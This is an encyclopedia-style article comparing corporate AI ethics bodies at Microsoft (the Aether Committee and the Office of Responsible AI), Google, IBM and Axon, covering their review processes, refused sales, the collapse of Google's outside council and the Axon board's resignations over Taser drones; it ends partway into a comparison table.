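# Microsoft's Aether Committee compared with other corporate AI ethics bodies

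## Microsoft's advisory committee and its governance office, 2016 to 2020

An AI ethics body is a committee, board or office that a company sets up to judge or guide its own use of artificial intelligence (AI). Microsoft, Google, IBM and Axon, a maker of police equipment, all created such bodies in the second half of the 2010s. Microsoft's is the Aether Committee, a group of employees that has advised the company's leaders since 2016 or 2017. Since 2019 it has worked alongside the Office of Responsible AI (ORA), which writes Microsoft's internal rules on AI and reviews its riskier projects.

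Corporate AI ethics bodies differ in whether their members come from inside or outside the company, whether they advise or decide, and whether outsiders can see their decisions. Insiders know the products and can see confidential plans, but they depend on the company for their jobs. A company may reject an advisory body's advice, so the body's influence depends on who listens to it. If outsiders cannot see a body's decisions, they have only the company's word that it changed anything. This problem affects almost everything below, because most of the public information about Aether comes from Microsoft or from people who work there.

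### How Aether began

Aether stands for AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist and a director of Microsoft's research laboratories, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded the committee.

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter, and within days users had it posting hateful messages. About three months after Microsoft withdrew Tay, chief executive Satya Nadella published an article in Slate arguing that humans and AI could live in harmony if developers kept to strict safeguards. In an April 2020 feature for IT Pro, *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, Dale Walker traced the company's internal AI policies to Nadella's article.

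Sources differ on whether Aether started in 2016 or 2017. *Our approach to responsible AI*, a short Microsoft paper from 2020, gives 2016. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?*, an undated Microsoft web page, and an interview with ORA's head, Natasha Crampton, on Microsoft's British news site all give 2017. *Aether Committee*, an undated page on Horvitz's website, dates the founding to 2016 but the "first year" to 2017. Perhaps Horvitz and Smith agreed on the committee in 2016 and it began work the next year, but that is a guess.

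One of Aether's early jobs was to help write Microsoft's six AI principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft published them in a 2018 book, *The Future Computed*. Principles this general rarely settle a case. A salesperson cannot tell from a commitment to fairness whether to sell face recognition to a prison. Much of Aether's work, and later ORA's, has been to determine how the principles apply to such cases.

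### Members, working groups and the enquiry line

Aether draws its members from inside Microsoft. According to Axios' *Microsoft out-savvies Google on AI ethics*, it included more than 100 employees by April 2019, and Smith and Harry Shum, then the head of AI and research, led it at the executive level. Horvitz chaired the committee. Its members came from engineering, sales and research, and IT Pro also mentions one from the company's Office of the Chief Economist.

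The committee assigns subjects to working groups. In its 2020 paper, Microsoft listed six, covering sensitive uses of AI, bias and fairness, the explanation of AI reasoning, reliability and safety, interaction between people and AI, and engineering practice. Some groups built software as well as writing guidance, and helped produce Fairlearn, which developers use to measure and reduce bias in a model, and InterpretML, which helps them work out why a model gave a particular result.

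In 2020, Jessica Cussins Newman, a research fellow at the University of California, Berkeley, made Aether one of three case studies in *Decision Points in AI Governance*. Newman interviewed Horvitz, among others, and the study contained previously unpublished information about the committee's structure, as VentureBeat reported at the time. Newman counted seven working groups, one more than Microsoft did. The committee's size is less clear. Wright (2020), in *Research summary*, a digest of Newman's study for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, gives "about 23 members from each major department", which could mean 23 in total or 23 from each department. If the main committee had 23 members, the figure of more than 100 in Axios may include the working groups.

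Wright also describes Ask Aether, an enquiry line open to every department at Microsoft. An employee could raise a concern about an AI project there, and the committee would send senior management a written report on it. In principle, this let employees reach the top of the company without first persuading their own manager. According to Wright, Newman welcomed both the line and the involvement of executives. Neither summary of the study gives the number of employees who used the line or the outcome of their questions.

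### The Sensitive Uses review

Aether's most consequential work was a review process for risky projects. In 2017 its working group on sensitive uses proposed criteria for picking out the AI applications that needed special scrutiny before release. As *Aether Committee* sets them out, an application qualifies if its use or misuse has a significant probability of doing any of the following:

- causing significant physical or psychological injury to a person;
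- damaging a person's legal position or life opportunities, for example their immigration status, their rights in the criminal justice system, or their access to credit, work, housing, health care or insurance;
- restricting a person's human rights, including privacy, freedom of movement, freedom of expression and peaceful assembly.

The word "misuse" means that a product team cannot avoid review by showing that its product is harmless when customers use it as intended.

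Horvitz's page describes this definition as "remarkably stable", and the criteria in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) are close to the list above. The criteria did change somewhat around 2020, though. Walker's article from that year and Microsoft's training material both list the denial of services such as loans or housing instead of the broader item on legal position. Walker also lists anything involving the public sector.

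Microsoft's training material *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes a real case in which a law enforcement agency asked the company for a face recognition system. The agency wanted to use it to check drivers' identities during traffic stops, check people in more quickly at a prison, and confirm prisoners' identities as they moved around the building.

An employee first recognised that the request might meet the criteria and entered all three uses in a central submission tool. The case then went to the local Responsible AI Champ, an employee who advises colleagues on AI policy alongside their regular job. The Champ gathered the facts with ORA, the account team and the customer.

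At this stage a Champ also follows a set procedure for judging the effects on individuals and society, and looks through past cases. If Microsoft has already dealt with a similar request, the Champ can draw on that guidance instead of escalating the case. In this case, staff decided that all three uses needed more expertise and sent them to Aether's Sensitive Uses working group.

The working group gave a separate answer for each use. It declined to support using the technology in traffic stops because it judged that use premature. Officers would have been trying to spot "persons of interest" in uncontrolled conditions, where a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, and the technology is more likely to misidentify women and minorities. Microsoft explained this to the agency, which dropped the idea.

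Microsoft conditionally approved the two prison uses. It would help build a proof of concept, provided that people kept appropriate control over the system and that the agency and Microsoft could exchange feedback about it. The agency also had to train its staff and come back to Microsoft before deploying the system for anything else.

The working group could pass harder cases to the full Aether Committee, which advised the Senior Leadership Team, the company's top executives. The executives made the final decision on new kinds of cases with high stakes. According to Horvitz's page, along with its summary of the case, Aether often gave them several options and an assessment of the tradeoffs.

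Aether was formally an advisory body. Yet in the training case Microsoft describes the working group as taking "separate decisions", and the company acted on them, so for cases below the top level the advice could amount to a ruling. The example is a weak test of this, because the agency gave up the traffic stops once it heard the objection. Executives never had to decide whether to back the working group against a customer who insisted.

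The case closely resembles one that Smith described publicly in April 2019, when he said that Microsoft had recently refused a California law enforcement agency that wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. According to The Star's *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns* (2019), Microsoft refused because the system, trained mostly on pictures of white men, would have led police to hold innocent women and minorities for questioning disproportionately often. In a blog post, Microsoft (2021) credited this refusal to the Sensitive Uses review and said it had drawn a "red line" against this use as early as 2018.

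The two accounts may describe the same case, but this is uncertain. The training page does not name the agency, and it lists ORA as a participant, although by most accounts ORA did not exist until 2019. Microsoft may have described a 2018 case as if it had followed the procedure adopted later, or it may have received two similar requests.

### What moved to the Office of Responsible AI

Until 2019 Aether advised on difficult questions and ran the review process, but had no authority to make rules. Walker, writing in IT Pro, called it a non-binding body "without the powers to create or enforce policy" and said its limits had soon become clear. Microsoft responded by creating ORA, which Aether helped set up. Walker dates the office to 2018, but Horvitz's page gives 2019. Crampton, previously Aether's chief counsel, has led ORA since July 2019.

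The new office took over the Sensitive Uses review, responsibility for the company's AI rules, and Microsoft's efforts to shape laws and standards on AI. The main set of rules is the Responsible AI Standard, which turns the six principles into requirements for product teams. The office also trains staff and helps customers adopt similar practices.

Microsoft issued the first version of the Standard internally in the autumn of 2019 and piloted it with ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams. Microsoft reported that the pilot teams liked the examples of how problems arise, but some struggled with the open-ended text and asked for more concrete requirements. In April 2020 Crampton was still describing a pilot, and expected the Standard to reach the whole company in 2021. For most of this period, Microsoft had a working review process for the riskiest cases but only a trial version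 of the rules for everything else.

Aether kept the advisory work. It studies new questions for senior executives, ORA and engineering teams, and in later years it has also done technical work on tracing the origin of media and studied AI models before release. Crampton called ORA the "governance complement to the advisory function" of Aether. Aether can bring in researchers who understand a new technology well, but it cannot oblige a product team to do anything. ORA can set requirements and run a process every day, and it needs Aether's researchers when a case has no precedent. ORA wrote the Standard with help from Aether's experts.

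In another undated training page, Microsoft describes its Senior Leadership Team, which sat above both Aether and ORA, as the final decision-maker on the most sensitive and novel matters. So although ORA could write and administer binding rules, the hardest decisions stayed with the people who also run the business.

The handover explains why descriptions of the review conflict. In April 2020 Walker described Aether and ORA sorting cases together and passing recommendations up to the executives. By January 2021, according to Microsoft's blog post, employees reported cases to ORA for "triage and review", and cases without precedent received a fuller deliberation. On Horvitz's page, which dates from 2023 or later because it mentions the AI model GPT-4, ORA oversees and operates the review, as it still does in the 2026 report. In the face recognition case on the undated training page, ORA helps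 at the start and Aether's working group gives the answer, which fits 2019 or 2020 better than any later date.

### Refused sales and what Microsoft has disclosed

Horvitz made the strongest public claim for Aether's influence in April 2018, in a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University. "Significant sales have been cut off," he said, adding that "this committee has teeth". Boyle (2018) reported in *Microsoft is turning down some sales over AI ethics* that Microsoft had let other sales go ahead with written limits, one of which ruled out face recognition. CIO Dive, in a story it clarified after publication, described the rejected buyers as potential customers, which suggests that Microsoft turned away new business and did not cancel existing contracts.

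Horvitz did not name the customers or the uses that Microsoft had refused, and it is unclear how large a "significant" sale was. The claim came from the committee's own founder, and outsiders could not check it. Companies have ordinary reasons to withhold such details, since customers would soon stop sharing their plans with a company that publicised the customers it rejected. But a company that had refused very little would also have reason to withhold them.

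Microsoft has disclosed somewhat more since then. In his account of the California agency, Smith gave the type of customer, the use and the reason. In January 2021 Microsoft said it had processed over 200 Sensitive Uses cases since July 2019 and had declined to build some applications as a result, but it did not say how many. By mid-2026 the total had passed 1,900 submissions. These figures are good evidence that employees use the process, but it is hard to tell from them how often it stops anything.

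Microsoft (2022) later gave a fuller account of one conditional approval, for Custom Neural Voice, a service that imitates a particular person's voice. Horvitz (2022), in *AI Advances, Responsibilities, and Governance*, listed fraud, impersonation and deception among the service's risks. After a Sensitive Uses review, Microsoft restricted which customers could have the service, defined the acceptable uses in advance, and added technical checks to help ensure that the speaker takes an active part in creating the voice. Outsiders can at least see these limits, because customers have to apply for access.

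Face recognition for the police shows how hard it is to separate Aether's influence from other pressures. In June 2020 Smith announced that Microsoft would not sell the technology to any US police department until the country had a national law governing it. This turned the refusal of a particular use into a general bar on a class of customer. But Vanian (2020) reported in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* that Amazon had announced a one-year halt the day before, and that IBM had said earlier the same week that it would stop selling the technology. Aether's earlier work may have made the decision easier, but it is unlikely to account for the timing.

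Aether's advice is hardest to trace in military work. In 2019 Microsoft won a $10 billion contract to rebuild the US Department of Defense's cloud computing system. According to Wright's summary of Newman, the company held that its AI principles did not rule out working with the military, as long as the system was safe, reliable and accountable. Aether never published an objection. It helped write Microsoft's internal policy on defence contracts, according to VentureBeat, and it apparently raised a policy concern at an executive retreat that year. Wright does not record what the concern was or how the executives responded.

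## Google's outside council and internal reviews, 2018 to 2025

Google set up its ethics arrangements after a staff revolt over its contract with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the next month (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Pichai published Google's AI Principles on 7 June, only days after the company confirmed that it would not renew the contract (Associated Press, *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*).

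Seven of the principles were general aims much like Microsoft's, such as fairness, safety, privacy and accountability. Google also listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, with an allowance for risky projects whose benefits Google believed would substantially outweigh the risks;
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people;
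- technologies that gather or use information for surveillance in violation of internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

On paper, Google had gone further than Microsoft, whose six principles name values but rule nothing out. But Google's list left a lot to judgement. Pichai said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). Even the weapons clause might not have ruled out Maven. The software could have helped make drone strikes more accurate, but Google might have argued that the software's principal purpose was to analyse images.

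The surveillance clause was also hard to apply. Four years after the pledge, Google was still testing a framework to help reviewers decide which surveillance projects broke it, according to the company's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). Part of that year's work was to define what counts as a relevant international norm.

### How the internal review worked

In December 2018 Google described a review process with three groups. The Responsible Innovation team ran the process day to day and reviewed projects first. Its full-time and part-time members included ethicists, user researchers, lawyers and human rights specialists. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on particular technologies and uses. A council of senior executives, which Google later called the Advanced Technology Review Council, handled the hardest cases and any decision that affected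 several products.

Any employee could ask for a review, and the central team also searched upcoming research and customer deals for risky projects. Reviewers compared each project with the principles and past cases, consulted specialists if necessary, and suggested changes for the product team to make. If this did not resolve the matter, the executives could order significant changes or stop the project, according to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020).

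Google's cloud computing business added its own committees. One reviewed AI products the business was developing. Another, made up of four senior executives, reviewed custom projects for customers, and its decisions had to be unanimous. One doubtful member could therefore hold up a sale, although the committee could refer disputed cases to a higher level.

Credit scoring provides the best evidence that these reviews led Google to turn down business. According to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update*, the cloud product committee decided in 2019 against a product for judging whether people were creditworthy. It thought that a system built with the technology and data of the time could disadvantage people by gender or race. The committee reconsidered in mid-2020 and reached the same decision. The deal committee then turned down many custom projects of the same kind, and Google eventually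 paused all such custom work. This account comes from Google alone, but it gives the product, the reason and the sequence of decisions, which is more than Microsoft has disclosed about the sales that Horvitz said Aether had cut off.

In 2018 Google's executive council backed a proposal not to offer a general-purpose face recognition service until the company had worked through the technical and policy questions. Google later released a much narrower service that helps media companies find celebrities in their footage. Before the release, it hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a nonprofit, to assess the service's effects on human rights. BSR warned that customers might use the tool for surveillance. Google adopted BSR's recommendations, which included accepting only vetted customers, defining "celebrity" narrowly and letting celebrities opt out.

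Google gave running totals of its reviews but described refusals mostly through examples like these. It had completed more than 100 reviews by December 2018, and its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) reported "hundreds" of projects reviewed in the first year. In 2018 the company said that most cases had fitted the principles, and in 2022 it said that most were approved if teams applied the reviewers' suggestions. A typical review therefore ended in a modified product. Outsiders cannot tell whether the proposals were mostly sound or the reviewers mostly lenient.

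### The outside council

Google had said in December 2018 that it would add a group of outside experts to this system. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). The council was to consider hard questions under the principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning, and give Google "diverse perspectives". It would meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

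The eight members were:

- Alessandro Acquisti, a behavioural economist and privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University;
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa;
- De Kai, a researcher in language processing at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology;
- Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of Trumbull, a company with expertise in drones and other unmanned systems;
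- Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath;
- Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank;
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at the University of Oxford;
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state.

Within days, on 31 March, Acquisti announced on Twitter that he would not join the council, saying only that he did not believe it was the right forum for him. On 1 April a group of employees published an open letter calling for Google to remove James, whom they described as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". Kowitt (2019), in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*, reported that the letter cited several of James's tweets, including her opposition to the Equality Act, a bill to prohibit discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity.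 Gibbens's presence was also controversial, reviving the argument about military uses of Google's AI, according to Reuters' *Google to pull plug on AI ethics council* (2019), which drew on earlier reporting by Vox.

Estimates of the petition's size vary. Bergen's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* (2019) reported hundreds of signatures. A few days later, O'Brien and Lerman's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* reported more than 2,400, and MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* reported nearly 2,500. Bergen's figure may have been out of date.

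On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google closed the council. The company said that ATEAC could not function as intended "in the current environment" and that Google would find other ways to get outside opinions.

### Why the council failed

The choice of members was the immediate cause. The staff campaign was about James, and Google could probably have ended it by removing her. Some critics objected to the membership more broadly. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at Cal Poly, complained to MIT Technology Review that the council had only one philosopher and looked like a list of "some important people we know".

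The strongest argument for including James was that a council on the social effects of AI should not draw all its members from one political side. Google's products affect people of all political views, and a panel without conservatives would have struggled to claim that it spoke for the public. Bryson, who described herself as a liberal and had committed to staying on, told O'Brien and Lerman before the council closed that political diversity on the panel made sense. She also rejected the view that the council was just for show.

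Critics replied that James's views bore directly on the council's work, since AI systems that classify people can do particular harm to minorities. According to the letter, appointing James undermined Google's own position on fairness. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group, wanted any such body to work from international human rights law, which he thought excluded people with a record of discrimination. Bryson's point and Gregory's are compatible. Google could have looked for a conservative member whose record did not raise this objection, although some staff might have protested anyway.

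Google did not foresee the trouble partly because it consulted too little. Insiders told Axios that the company had not consulted many of its own experts when it formed the council. Ellen Pao, the founder of the diversity group Project Include, criticised Google for not telling the members who else would be serving. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, pointed out that Google had never explained how it chose them. The company already had a review team that included ethicists and human rights specialists, who might well have predicted how staff would react to James.

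ATEAC also had no defined power. Google had not said it would follow the council's advice, or even respond to it. Several of the experts in MIT Technology Review thought this was the deeper problem, and Gregory said such a group needed the authority to say no to projects. Raicu doubted that four meetings a year could influence products that developers were constantly changing. Liz O'Sullivan, who had left another AI company over its work on Maven, told O'Brien and Lerman that boards without authority to restrain a company seemed to exist "for the press of it all". Critics call this ethics washing, and by then it was a common charge against AI ethics bodies.

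ATEAC's lack of power probably did not cause its collapse in nine days, since the employees' campaign was about who sat on it. That lack of power would have mattered more if the council had survived. It did make the council easy to abandon, because Google gave up only advice.

### Axios's comparison with Microsoft

Shortly after the closure, Axios compared the two companies' approaches and judged that Microsoft had shown "more political savvy". It credited Microsoft with gathering views widely, publishing its principles and sticking to them even when its positions were unpopular, including on military work. It said Google had gone from case to case, signing up to Maven and dropping it, then appointing a council and dropping that. Axios was criticizing Google's execution, and said it was not clear that Google's positions were any more controversial than Microsoft's.

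The comparison is fair on public relations, but it is between an outside council and an internal committee. Aether's members were employees, so Microsoft never had to defend a list of outsiders in public. Google's internal review was a closer counterpart to Aether, and it had handled more than 100 cases by the time Google announced ATEAC. Axios mentioned that Google had an internal committee with a much lower profile than Aether, but did not compare how the two worked.

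Google's and Microsoft's internal reviews were fairly similar. In each company, specialists examined risky projects, took advice from experts elsewhere in the business and sent the hardest cases to senior executives. Google's experts may have had slightly more formal power. The company wrote in 2019 that they had the authority to make decisions about product launches, while Aether was formally advisory. Neither company let outsiders see more than a few selected cases.

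### The departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Internal bodies avoid the kind of public fight that ended ATEAC, but their members work for the company they are judging. Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team, showed that this can lead to conflict. Their team did research, was separate from the Responsible Innovation team, and did not run the reviews. Gebru was best known for showing that face recognition systems identify white people more accurately than Black people.

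In early December 2020 Gebru said Google had fired her by email. Google said it had accepted her resignation after a conflict over a research paper critical of its technology. According to Fortune, executives had demanded that she retract the paper or remove the Google authors from it. In January 2021 the company locked Mitchell out of its network. The education company DeepLearning.AI reported in a news item, *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team*, that Google later dismissed her.

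Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) traced both departures to a disagreement over the pair's paper on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Google disputes this. Whether Gebru resigned or was fired, the conflict began when executives tried to stop her from publishing criticism under the company's name. Employees who reviewed products had reason to pay attention, even if nobody had interfered with their own work.

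In February 2021 Google put its responsible AI researchers under a single executive, Marian Croak, who later promised to double the size of the ethics team. Google wrote in its 2021 report that it had revised its process for reviewing research after "a prominent researcher left", and had assigned human resources specialists to examine some sensitive departures. It also described a responsible AI team that was growing to 200 experts, but that team merged dozens of existing groups, so the figure does not show how many people Google had hired. In June 2022 some former members told Tech Brew that they had seen little progress.

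The executive council also took up large language models in 2021. It allowed research to continue "cautiously" but ruled that Google should not launch any such model without a full review under the AI Principles. LaMDA, an early conversational model, had gone through eleven reviews by the end of 2022. Google held back Imagen, which generates pictures from text, partly because reviewers and researchers had found stereotypes in its output.

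### The end of the Responsible Innovation team

Generative AI greatly increased the reviewers' workload. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports more than 500 reviews that year, more than double the previous year's number. Most covered plans to turn generative AI research into products. Google had moved the Responsible Innovation team into its compliance office in 2022, and it now planned to spread the review work across the company and make it part of ordinary risk management.

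In January 2024 Google split up its responsible AI innovation team. The team's founder and leader, Jen Gennai, left suddenly, and about 90% of the staff moved to the trust and safety team in the global affairs division, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Some employees questioned whether Google could still meet its commitment to develop AI responsibly.

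The change was defensible, since a small central team could not easily review every generative AI product and most of its staff kept working on safety in some form. But Google lost a group whose main job was to hold projects to the AI Principles, along with the person who had built it. The effect on decisions is hard to judge because Google's disclosures changed at the same time. The summary of results in its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) gives figures for research papers, education spending and the security professionals who have taken Google's self-assessment of AI risks, but not for reviews.

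### The 2025 principles and the reviews that remain

In February 2025 Google replaced its principles with a shorter set built around "bold innovation", responsible development and collaboration. It removed the list of uses it would not pursue, which had included pledges on weapons and surveillance. *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, did not mention that the two pledges had been removed. In it, Google argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and international bodies had since published their own frameworks, and that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. It wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to build AI that "supports national security".

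Some of the old limits survived in a looser form. Google still promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. It had also warned in its earlier principles that the list of excluded uses might evolve. But reviewers lost their simplest argument, which was that a project was a weapon and the 2018 text ruled out weapons. An employee who objects now has to argue that the harm outweighs the benefit, and national security now counts as a benefit. The company's leaders were able to make this change even though reviewers had applied the principles for nearly seven years.

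Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, has also had its own internal reviewers. According to its undated page *Responsibility & Safety*, the laboratory's Responsibility and Safety Council checks research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles and advises the teams involved. Chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, co-chair the council. A separate AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), future systems with broadly human-level abilities or better.

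By February 2026 Google's reviews were tied closely to product launches. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves the release of models. Applications built on those models go through central risk reviews by experts and, in some cases, further forums for particular product types. An AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet board members makes recommendations on longer-term questions. The Launch Review forum has a clear power to approve releases, which ATEAC never had, but its decisions are internal.

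Google has not brought back a standing outside council. Instead, it consults outsiders on particular products, as it did with BSR. Before releasing Gemini 3 in late 2025, it gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and obtained assessments from independent testers such as Apollo Research. These outsiders could report what they found, but Google decided whether to release the model.

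## Boards at IBM and Axon and the dispute over ethics washing, 2018 to 2026

Axon recruited outsiders for its ethics board in 2018. IBM created its AI Ethics Board in 2019, the year Google's outside council collapsed, and filled it with its own executives and specialists. IBM's board has more formal power than Axon's ever had, but the public knows much more about what Axon's board did.

### IBM's AI Ethics Board

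In an account marking the fifth anniversary of its AI ethics board, IBM (2024) said the board's mission was to provide "governance and decision-making" on the AI the company develops, deploys and uses. The board's co-chairs were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Francesca Rossi, its global leader for AI ethics.

Each IBM business unit has AI Ethics Focal Points, employees who look for ethical problems in proposed projects, deal with those they can, and forward the rest to the board. Reviewers consider what data the technology was built with, who will use it and where, and whether someone could later use it to cause harm. They then attach conditions, which IBM calls guardrails, to the project. The Policy Advisory Committee, a group of IBM's most senior leaders, oversees the board.

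Much of IBM's process resembles Microsoft's. IBM's Focal Points do roughly the same job as Microsoft's Responsible AI Champs, and both companies put top executives above the reviewers. But Microsoft gives the advisory work to Aether and the rules and reviews to ORA, while IBM's board does some of each. It reviews cases, publishes positions on new technology, and contributes to a baseline of AI principles that IBM draws from regulations and voluntary commitments.

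Combining these jobs probably makes it easier to act on the board's conclusions, because several members run parts of the company. It also means that people with products to sell help judge the risks. In 2024, one member was the general manager of product management for IBM's data and AI software. IBM has also used the board's research in that software. The board's white paper on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind generative AI, became a catalogue of more than 60 risks, which IBM put into its watsonx.governance product.

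IBM reported that it had trained more than 600 suppliers in technology ethics by the end of 2023. It did not report how many projects the board had reviewed, changed or refused, or whether the Policy Advisory Committee had ever overruled it. IBM also did not mention its best-known refusal, the June 2020 decision to stop selling face recognition, so readers cannot tell whether the board had any part in it. A board that decides should be stronger than one that only advises, but IBM's account describes no refusals by which to judge its board.

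### Axon's outside board

Axon makes the Taser, an electric shock weapon, and is the largest producer of police body cameras in the United States. In 2018 it set up a board of outside experts on AI, privacy, civil liberties and law enforcement. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) states that the board's purpose was to advise, "not to formally approve particular products". Axon also invited civil liberties and racial justice advocates, but most declined, and critics published an open letter about the board's composition and working principles.

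The board concluded in its report that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. At a minimum, it wanted the technology to become far more accurate and to work equally well across races, genders and other groups. It also said that no place should adopt face recognition without an open, democratic process, and it did not decide whether use on body cameras could ever be justified. It asked Axon to commit to not developing face-matching products. Axon agreed, according to a summary by New York University's Policing Project, *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*.

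This is better evidence of influence than Microsoft or IBM has offered, because anyone can compare the board's advice with what the company did. Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, later wrote that police agencies had wanted the technology, so the decision also had a downside for the company.

### The Taser drone vote and the resignations

In 2021 Axon told the board about ION, a planned Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot and fire remotely. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes the review that followed, which lasted more than a year. The board decided to consider only the most promising use, stopping an armed person without sending an officer close. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so police facing someone with a weapon often use guns instead.

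Members first designed the safest pilot they could. A supervisor would have to approve each shot before the weapon would fire, and officers would have to be on the scene. Police would need authorisation from lawmakers, and the public would get video of every incident. The board then voted eight to four to recommend that Axon not run even this version.

Some members feared that police would misuse the weapon, or that operators looking at a screen would find it easier to hurt people. Others worried that officers would use force more often. Axon paid for a review of research on that question, which found only three studies of cause and effect. In Chicago, use of force rose 10% after officers received Tasers, with no fall in the use of guns, though it declined once Axon changed its training materials. A British study found a 23% rise, but the Tasers were not assigned at random. In a Las Vegas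 study, officers replaced some higher levels of force with Tasers, but only in a training exercise. This evidence could not settle the matter, and all the members acknowledged that the decision was difficult. Smith said that the former police chiefs on the board had supported the proposal.

On 2 June 2022, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones for schools. A gunman had recently killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. According to *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022), the drones would wait in school ceilings until a teacher pressed a panic button and a trained pilot took control.

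The board had never reviewed this use and had not yet explained its vote to Axon. Its operating principles required the company to involve it as early as possible in the development of a new product. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the board, told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting it (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*).

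Nine of the twelve members of Axon's AI Ethics Board resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always understood their role to be advisory and that Axon had rejected their advice before. This time, they said, the company had not consulted them, and its plan relied on the constant real-time surveillance they had warned against for years. Axon paused the project as the resignations became public.

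In *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (Balsamo, 2022), Smith said he had announced the idea partly because he was "catastrophically disappointed" by the police in Uvalde, who waited more than an hour to confront the gunman. He said he had wanted to start a public conversation, and that the members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. Police Magazine quoted him calling the school drone "an idea, not a product". But Friedman asked Balsamo, "What's the emergency?" If the drone was years away, Axon had plenty of time to ask its board first.

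### The new council and the Edmonton trial

Axon introduced a replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, in September 2022. An Axon executive vice president leads it, and it advises on a limited number of products each year. A year later, The Markup found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles on Axon's website. The old board's reports also appeared to be gone. Axon was still interested in armed robots, which it described in April 2023 as an early concept for the longer term.

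Axon returned to face recognition on 3 December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing it on body cameras. The police said they were the first force in the world to try Axon's version (Edmonton Police Service, *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition*, 2025). An Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado reported that about 50 officers wore the cameras, which checked faces against a list of 6,341 people whom police had flagged as dangerous or likely to escape, and another of 724 people wanted on serious warrants. Officers did not learn of matches during their shifts, and staff analysed the results later at the station.

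In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) called the trial "early-stage field research", not a launch. He argued that the technology had become significantly more accurate and promised that a person would check every match. He mentioned "insights" from the new council but did not say what it had advised. He recalled Axon's refusal in 2019 without mentioning the board that had recommended it.

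The old board's conditions are a useful test of the trial. Axon said accuracy had improved but acknowledged to the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle could still affect it more for people with darker skin. Friedman said the company should publish its evaluations. He thought a pilot was "a great idea" in principle but saw none of the transparency or accountability that should come with one.

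The trial also went through little democratic process. Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's privacy assessment on the day they announced the trial. She said the police needed her approval before starting, and they disagreed, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The Edmonton Police Commission, which oversees the force, said it had no objections.

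In April 2026, CBC News' *Edmonton police emails, documents provide new information on Canada-first AI facial recognition* (2026) described documents that identified the face recognition model's supplier, which Axon had declined to name, as the Israeli company Corsight AI. The documents also mentioned a system outage and a possible extension of the trial. McLeod was still reviewing the project at that point, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026).

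### Five design choices

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, divided the design of such a board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. They listed options for each and considered how these might affect risk, but did not test which boards work best. The table applies the five choices to IBM's board and Axon's original one.

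| Choice | IBM's board | Axon's board, 2018 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
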